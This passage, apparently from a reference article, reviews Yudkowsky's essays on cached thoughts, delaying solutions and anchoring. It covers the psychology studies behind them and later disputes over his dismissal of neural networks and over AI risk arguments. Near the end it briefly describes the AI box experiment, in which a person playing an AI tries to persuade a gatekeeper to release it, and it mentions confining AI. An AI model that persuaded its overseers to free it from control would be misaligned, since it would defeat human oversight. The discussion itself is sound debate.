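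Maier demonstrated the rule with a role-play. Three workers of differing ability rotate among three jobs on an assembly line, mainly because the most able worker, who is also the most dominant, wants to avoid boredom. An efficiency expert says that output would rise by 20% if they stopped rotating and the most able worker took the hardest job and the least able took the easiest. The workers and a foreman then discuss the proposal. Groups that aren't given the rule immediately start arguing about productivity versus autonomy and boredom. Groups that are given the rule are much more likely to find a compromise in which the two more able workers rotate and the third stays on the easiest job, which raises output by 19%.

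Both percentages are given in the exercise rather than measured. The expert's plan produces slightly more than the compromise, so the compromise is better only if sparing two people from boredom is worth one point of productivity, a trade most people would probably accept. The role-play therefore measures whether a group notices a third option when the discussion starts with two.

Dawes does not say how many groups took part or how often each kind succeeded, so we can't tell from his account how large the effect was. Readers of the essay tried to trace the original study. One found no mention of Maier in a copy of Dawes's book and no publication by Maier that matched the description. Yudkowsky's footnote cites the first edition, and another reader thought the passage was missing from the second, which may explain why the first reader found no mention of Maier. A third reader listed several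 reports by Maier and his colleagues from 1959 to 1963 and a review article from 1967.

In 1960 Maier and L. Richard Hoffman asked groups that had already agreed on a solution to produce a second one, and the second tended to be better. This supports Maier's view that first solutions are often poor. But it also complicates the rule, because it suggests that a group can propose something early and still improve on it if someone makes the group try again.

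Dawes often used Maier's edict with groups he led, especially on hard problems. He had "no objective criterion" for judging their results, and wrote only that it appeared to help. Yudkowsky was far more confident, calling Dawes's remark "so true it's not even funny". He extended the rule to artificial intelligence and to people thinking alone, neither of which Maier's role-play tested.

Extending the rule to solitary thought is harder to justify. Much of Maier's explanation is social, since people defend what they have said in front of others. A group can also follow the rule by not mentioning solutions, whereas someone alone would have to avoid thinking of them. One commenter compared this to meditation and doubted that many people could do it. Yudkowsky conceded that it is difficult, but argued that holding off for even half a minute would be better than half a second.

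Several other readers suggested a more practical version, which is to write early ideas down and then return to the problem. One had just finished a course on TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems, where the instructors taught this and also had students use the early ideas to examine the problem further. Writing ideas down removes the need to suppress them, though it may not prevent people from becoming attached to them.

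Another commenter worried that the edict contradicted the usual advice to avoid "analysis paralysis". Someone replied that how much time to spend on a problem is a separate question from how to divide that time. Maier's groups presumably had a fixed amount of time, and the edict changed only how they used it. A group with an hour might spend the first twenty minutes on the problem and the other forty on solutions. This answers the worry if there is a deadline. Without one, "as thoroughly as possible" doesn't specify when to stop, so a person who dislikes committing to anything could keep discussing the problem and never choose a solution.

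Some readers had trouble imagining what such a discussion would sound like. A systems engineer answered that clients often arrived with a design in mind, so he asked them how they would know the problem was solved. When one group could not say, he offered them his pen as a solution. They objected that the pen didn't do something they needed, and he wrote that down as the first requirement.

A programmer in the same thread gave a counterexample, in which a concrete proposal revealed something about the problem that discussion had missed. He had asked about the purpose of a system several times and written little stories to check his understanding, then built a paper mock-up. When his manager tried it out, they both saw that the existing email software was enough, and cancelled the project. Delay probably helps most when proposals are hard to abandon, as they are when people have defended them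 in a meeting, and least when a rough version takes only an afternoon to make.

### Familiar answers and better ones

Yudkowsky illustrates stored answers with two anecdotes, the neighbour's advice about the chimney and Pirsig's student with her brick. The nearest laboratory evidence comes from research on mental set, the tendency to keep using a method that has worked before.

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water with three jars. To get 100 units with jars of 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems that could be solved the same way, they had to get 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. Many people used the old method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is much simpler. People who had not done the earlier problems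 nearly always found the simpler method.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied strong chess players in 2008, using a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a faster one, but their eye movements showed that they kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, the players found the shorter one.

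This is closer to a cached thought than anything in the priming experiments, because the players had learned the pattern long before the experiment and it influenced them while they believed they were looking elsewhere. The result also suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's remedy, since intending to search for another answer was not enough.

Examples can have a similar effect on designers. David Jansson and Steven Smith reported in 1991 that engineers and students who saw a sample design before they started tended to copy its features, including its faults. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. In one task, participants had to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. The sample cup broke that rule, and people who had seen it were more likely to break the rule too.

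Researchers can check solutions to the puzzle and cup problems, so these results are easier to interpret than studies of opinion. They can't check opinions about religion or death in the same way, and people have stronger reasons to keep those opinions. The experiments show that a familiar answer can keep people from seeing a better one, but they can't show how often this happens with beliefs.

### Resisting an anchor

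In his September 2007 essay on anchoring, Yudkowsky suggests that someone whose first numerical guess seems implausible should throw it away and estimate afresh instead of adjusting it. Because people seem to anchor even when told not to, he also recommends thinking briefly of an anchor that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction. For example, a buyer who hears an absurdly high price would briefly imagine an absurdly low one.

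Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested a related method in 2000. They took a ten-year-old car to German mechanics and dealers, mentioned a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what the car was worth. The experts who heard the higher figure gave higher estimates. When the researchers asked for arguments against the figure before asking for an estimate, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

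Mussweiler and his colleagues asked people for reasons against the anchor, whereas Yudkowsky suggests thinking of a second number, so their result supports his advice only indirectly. They based their method on the theory of selective accessibility, which has been doubted, but listing what is wrong with a price is sensible whatever causes anchoring, and it takes a buyer little effort.

It is harder to establish whether reading essays like Yudkowsky's makes people less biased. The 2012 survey of LessWrong readers included five questions adapted from research on biases, including one on anchoring. Unnamed, the commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky's account of anchoring, analyzed the answers and found that readers showed less bias than people in published studies on all four questions that allowed a comparison. They still showed clear bias on two or three of those questions. Readers with closer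 ties to the site, including those who had read more of the essays, did better on three questions, even after Unnamed controlled for measures of intelligence.

But the respondents chose to read the site and to take the survey. People who already reason carefully may enjoy long essays about reasoning, and some respondents had probably seen the questions before, since the essays discuss the same research. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read the essays, then tested them on unfamiliar problems, would be much more informative.

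## How the ideas were applied to AI

Several of the essays use artificial intelligence as an example, and people who work on AI safety still link to them. AI is also the hardest test of the essays' advice, because in 2007 Yudkowsky used neural networks to illustrate a stale idea, about five years before they began to overtake other approaches.

### Quick answers about AI

In *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, Yudkowsky writes that a surprising number of people he meets seem to know exactly how to build a general AI. The same people could not build much simpler programs, such as one that reads printed characters or one that predicts what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. He says most people take no more than fifteen seconds to settle the even harder problem of Friendly AI, his term for AI with a positive effect on the world.

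A reader who worked in AI replied that nobody they had met in the field was sure how to build general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he meant outsiders, such as a random person in Silicon Valley or on a chat channel, and that most AI researchers knew better. He added that researchers might still settle Friendly AI too quickly, because it is the more difficult problem. His figure of fifteen seconds is an impression from conversations, and he gives no count.

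His comparison with simpler programs is much less convincing now. Another reader objected that nobody could have ruled out in advance a single elegant method for general AI that would also solve the easier problems. People had concluded that there wasn't one only because researchers kept failing to find it. Large neural networks have since come much closer to such a method than most people expected. One model can now read text in a photograph, translate it and write a program to process it. Someone in 2007 could therefore have been right about general AI without knowing how to build a character-recognition program, though few of the people Yudkowsky met would have had good reasons for their answer.

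Films supply many of these quick answers. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", also from October 2007, Yudkowsky says that when advanced AI comes up, people mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. They know the stories are invented, but might defend them as a starting point because a science fiction writer has at least tried to imagine the future.

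Yudkowsky replies that writers choose events that make a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. Such an extinction may be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

Correcting for this is not enough, because a storyteller has to pick one outcome at every step instead of spreading probability over many, as a forecaster does. Suppose a plot depends on ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The viewer remembers one complete, vivid future, even though the chance that all ten details are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

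Yudkowsky also applies anchoring to predictions about AI. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* and asks how the real future will differ treats the film as the default, and may never question its assumption that humans and machines would fight as two armies. He thinks the worst effect is that people stop using their own imagination, like Pirsig's student when she tried to repeat what she had heard.

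The point about probability is sound whether or not films contaminate anyone's thinking. The closest evidence for contamination is an experiment by Gilbert and his colleagues in which distracted readers let details marked as false affect a prison sentence. That does not show that a film seen years ago affects a forecast. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a risk because it sounds like *The Terminator*, since a screenwriter's choice of plot is not evidence for or against an outcome.

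### Neural networks as a stale idea

Yudkowsky's lead example in "The 'Outside the Box' Box" was the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connections change during training. He wrote that everyone outside AI had the same stock idea for revolutionizing the field: logical AI had failed for decades, so researchers should use neural networks, which work like the brain. He added that people had been saying this for three decades and there was still no general intelligence.

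The outsiders Yudkowsky made fun of had named the right approach to AI. All the leading models are now neural networks, and they write software and prove new theorems.

Yudkowsky's view of the networks themselves is harder to establish. Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, quoted a 2008 post, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", where Yudkowsky said that 30 years without success did not justify any particular conclusion. He complained there that people were still selling an old idea as a new one. Michael Tontchev replied that Yudkowsky was criticizing the advertising of neural networks in that passage, not the networks. But in a comment from the same period, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "no fan of neurons".

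He also argued against the comparison with the brain. A neural network and a brain are both parallel and interconnected, but sharing one property doesn't mean they share others. An earthworm's brain is also parallel and interconnected, and nobody expects it to reason well. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to long natural selection rather than to being made of neurons. He did admire one network of about twenty neurons that controlled a robot, because its builders knew how it worked. Each neuron had its own name and equation.

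The earthworm example shows that a network of neurons is not enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show that a very large network will fail. One commenter argued that taking the brain comparison seriously means predicting that networks will reach human abilities at roughly the size of a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this kind of forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, under the heading "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Yudkowsky has read the book as predicting general AI in 2010, when Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power. The commenter found no sign that Moravec concluded general AI would arrive then.

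Quintin Pope cited the same writing in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) as a sign that Yudkowsky had not expected intelligence to emerge from neural networks. Pope acknowledged that, more precisely, Yudkowsky was rejecting an analogy, but a commenter still accused Pope of misrepresenting Yudkowsky.

### The dispute over the example

In 2023, readers argued again about "The 'Outside the Box' Box". One wrote that Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks because so many people liked them, and had then failed to foresee AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player. The same reader suspected that the essay's argument was why neural networks had taken people in AI safety by surprise. Another reader agreed with the basic point that "Eliezer was wrong."

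A defender replied that the 2007 slogan, "use neural networks", had contributed little to AlphaGo. Most of the difficulty was in finding a network design that could solve the problem and paying for computers fast enough to train it, and nobody could learn how to do either from the slogan. The defender added that if the popular slogan had been "we need faster computers", it would have looked pretty good. On this view, the example failed, but people who want new ideas still have to think about the problem, and showing that they are not traditionalists doesn't help.

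The critic agreed that the networks of 2007 needed further inventions, but thought the point was trivial. Enthusiasts had thought the direction was promising; they had not expected general intelligence from experiments that had already failed. The defender then accepted that the outcome was evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment about which approaches would work.

They disagreed about whether he might have withheld a better forecast to avoid encouraging dangerous research. The critic pointed out that he could have published a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. A hash reveals nothing at the time but lets the writer prove later what the text said.

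Yudkowsky's own statements make it unlikely that he had a secret forecast. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, to lead all the way to general AI. GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected the approach to go, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He has also written that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

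The claim that the essay misled other people has much less support. A commenter who was in MIRI's office the week of the AlphaGo announcement remembered people treating it as the kind of thing they had been predicting, though not as an event they had foreseen. Another recalled that the timing was an important surprise for Yudkowsky and many others at MIRI. When the first commenter asked the critic where the impression that MIRI had been caught off guard came from, the critic could not remember.

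Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's result seriously. In a reaction quoted by user-inactivated on the forum Hubski, he said that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, although a computer's victory at chess and robotic cars had not been.

The essay is unlikely to have caused the pessimism about neural networks, because many people who had no connection with it were also wrong about the timing. The writer Gwern Branwen told Bouchard's readers that neural networks were "astonishingly unimpressive" in 2008, when even an enthusiast's best result was winning a contest to read handwritten digits. Branwen named one person who had foreseen their success, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But Legg had relied partly on discoveries in neuroscience, and DeepMind later abandoned most of the research based on them.

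### A borrowed idea can be true

If outsiders in 2007 recommended neural networks only because they had heard other people do so, they would have recommended them whether or not the networks were likely to work. Their recommendation was therefore not evidence either way, and someone who gave the approach a 20% chance of success before hearing it should still have given it 20% afterwards.

Neural networks' 30 years of failure were some evidence against them, but logical AI had also failed for decades, so their failure was not much of a reason to prefer logical AI. It would have been more useful to ask what a network a thousand times larger might do, and whether performance was improving as networks grew. Recognizing a cached thought is a reason to ask such questions, but Yudkowsky did not go on to ask them in his essay.

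Yudkowsky's views on safety have held up better. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), he wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades of slow improvement, but that users had no idea how the networks made their decisions. He wrote that their developers had not been thinking about Friendly AI, and he did not believe anyone could add it to a finished design. He feared that the field would develop mature, powerful and public techniques that could produce dangerous AI, but that researchers would have to redo decades of work to produce Friendly AI.

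This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought neural networks were useless, since the fear makes sense only if they might work. Branwen thinks this fear was his main objection all along, and quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as saying in 2023 that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do". Another commenter replied that it hardly matters whether other approaches would have been safer if none of them ever had a chance of succeeding. The networks' opacity also doesn't prove the paper's stronger claim that such systems are unsuitable for building Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's version of Friendly AI had to improve itself repeatedly while preserving its goals exactly, and a system might be safe enough to use without meeting that standard.

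### Use in alignment research

More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*. Several of the posts are about MATS, a program that trains new researchers in alignment, which is now the usual name for the problem of Friendly AI. They include "MATS Models" (2022), "How (not) to choose a research project" (2022) and "My Advice for Incoming SERI MATS Scholars" (2023).

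"The Core of the Alignment Problem is...", another post from 2022, shows the rule in use. Before choosing a project, a group of MATS participants argued in a shared document about what the central difficulty was, to avoid becoming attached to a favorite solution. They then published a tidied version. A written description of the problem is useful to others even if the group's project fails, because readers can dispute it.

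In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader gave an older example from software. Kent Pitman, a member of the committee that standardized the programming language Common Lisp, credits his colleague Larry Masinter with making the committee separate descriptions of problems from proposed solutions.

These examples show that people use the rule, but they don't show whether it improves their research. A link doesn't necessarily mean agreement, and the title of one linking post, "Just Try It: Quantity Trumps Quality", suggests a different approach. Dawes's case for Maier's edict was clearest for problems with objectively good solutions, but alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as a good solution. A training program could test the rule by asking half its groups to delay their proposals and having outside researchers judge the projects without knowing which groups had delayed.

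Other writers have extended the vocabulary. In "Cached Selves" (2009), Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argued that people also store opinions about themselves and keep acting in line with things they once said or did. According to a 2021 note at the top of the post, most of the priming studies have probably failed to replicate. Logan Strohl's "naturalism" posts (2023) turn original seeing into a longer practice of patient, direct observation.

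A reading group at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the team behind LessWrong, linked to the essay for its 86th meeting in June 2026. A July 2026 post began a rereading of Yudkowsky's essays with "Seeing with Fresh Eyes".

### Thought experiments and new cached thoughts

One of the harshest critics had been running LessWrong's reading group for the book. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015) accuses Yudkowsky of praising empirical work while drawing firm conclusions about AI from thought experiments alone. One example is the argument that people could not predict a superintelligent AI, just as a chimpanzee could not predict a human. The critic objected that people can reason about things they cannot picture, as physicists do with eleven-dimensional space, and that an analogy does not specify when it holds.

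The critic used asteroid research as a model of good practice. Astronomers didn't know which asteroids might hit the Earth, so they built telescopes to find out, and others sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of. AI researchers could likewise test how an AI represents its goals, or which methods of confining it are effective.

A reply pointed out that this was itself an argument by analogy, from asteroids to AI. The commenter would have welcomed an experiment on whether MIRI's work made a good future more likely, but said nobody knew how to run one. The commenter added that people who insist on experiments may neglect important questions that are hard to test, and cited Yudkowsky's AI box experiment as an example of MIRI's interest in testing. In that experiment, one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The critic answered that this was a game whose rules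 favored the AI, and that it had little to do with how anyone would build or control one.

The two also disagreed about whether a thought experiment should change anyone's beliefs. The critic said it can only expose confusion or an outdated belief, and that any other change in belief requires a real test. Another participant replied that picking out a hypothesis as worth testing already means treating it as more likely than before.

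Both sides had a point in 2015, when there were no general AI systems to test. Researchers can now run experiments on language models, so relying on analogies is harder to justify for questions those experiments can answer. But tests on current models cannot settle how a much more capable one would behave.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, made a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expected evidence and found "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". Their commercial interest in the question is a reason to check their account of the book, but it doesn't refute the complaint.

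A different worry is that the community's own views of AI have become cached thoughts. One LessWrong commenter complained that some members still took their core beliefs about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays rather than from research on deep learning. Branwen, who saw earlier than Yudkowsky how capable large networks would become, attributed this to following that research more closely, not to any special immunity to groupthink. Branwen's attention to the research was about as close as anyone in the dispute came to taking Pirsig's advice to look at the brick.

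The vocabulary can make the problem worse if people apply it mainly to their opponents. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the book's underlying arguments already answer one critical review, though the answers are not always easy to pick up, since "people understandably have cached thoughts and anchor on examples". That may explain why a reviewer missed an answer, but the book's supporters have cached thoughts too, and the remark does not show who is right.

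Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments may have to rely on the record of the person making them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel disputed the common belief that Yudkowsky's record on AI was exceptionally good. One reader did not want a culture of attacking people's credibility instead of engaging with their arguments. Another replied that many people defer to Yudkowsky, so his past forecasts are fair evidence of how much to trust his next one. His mistake about neural networks belongs in that record, but considering it does not replace examining his arguments about safety.
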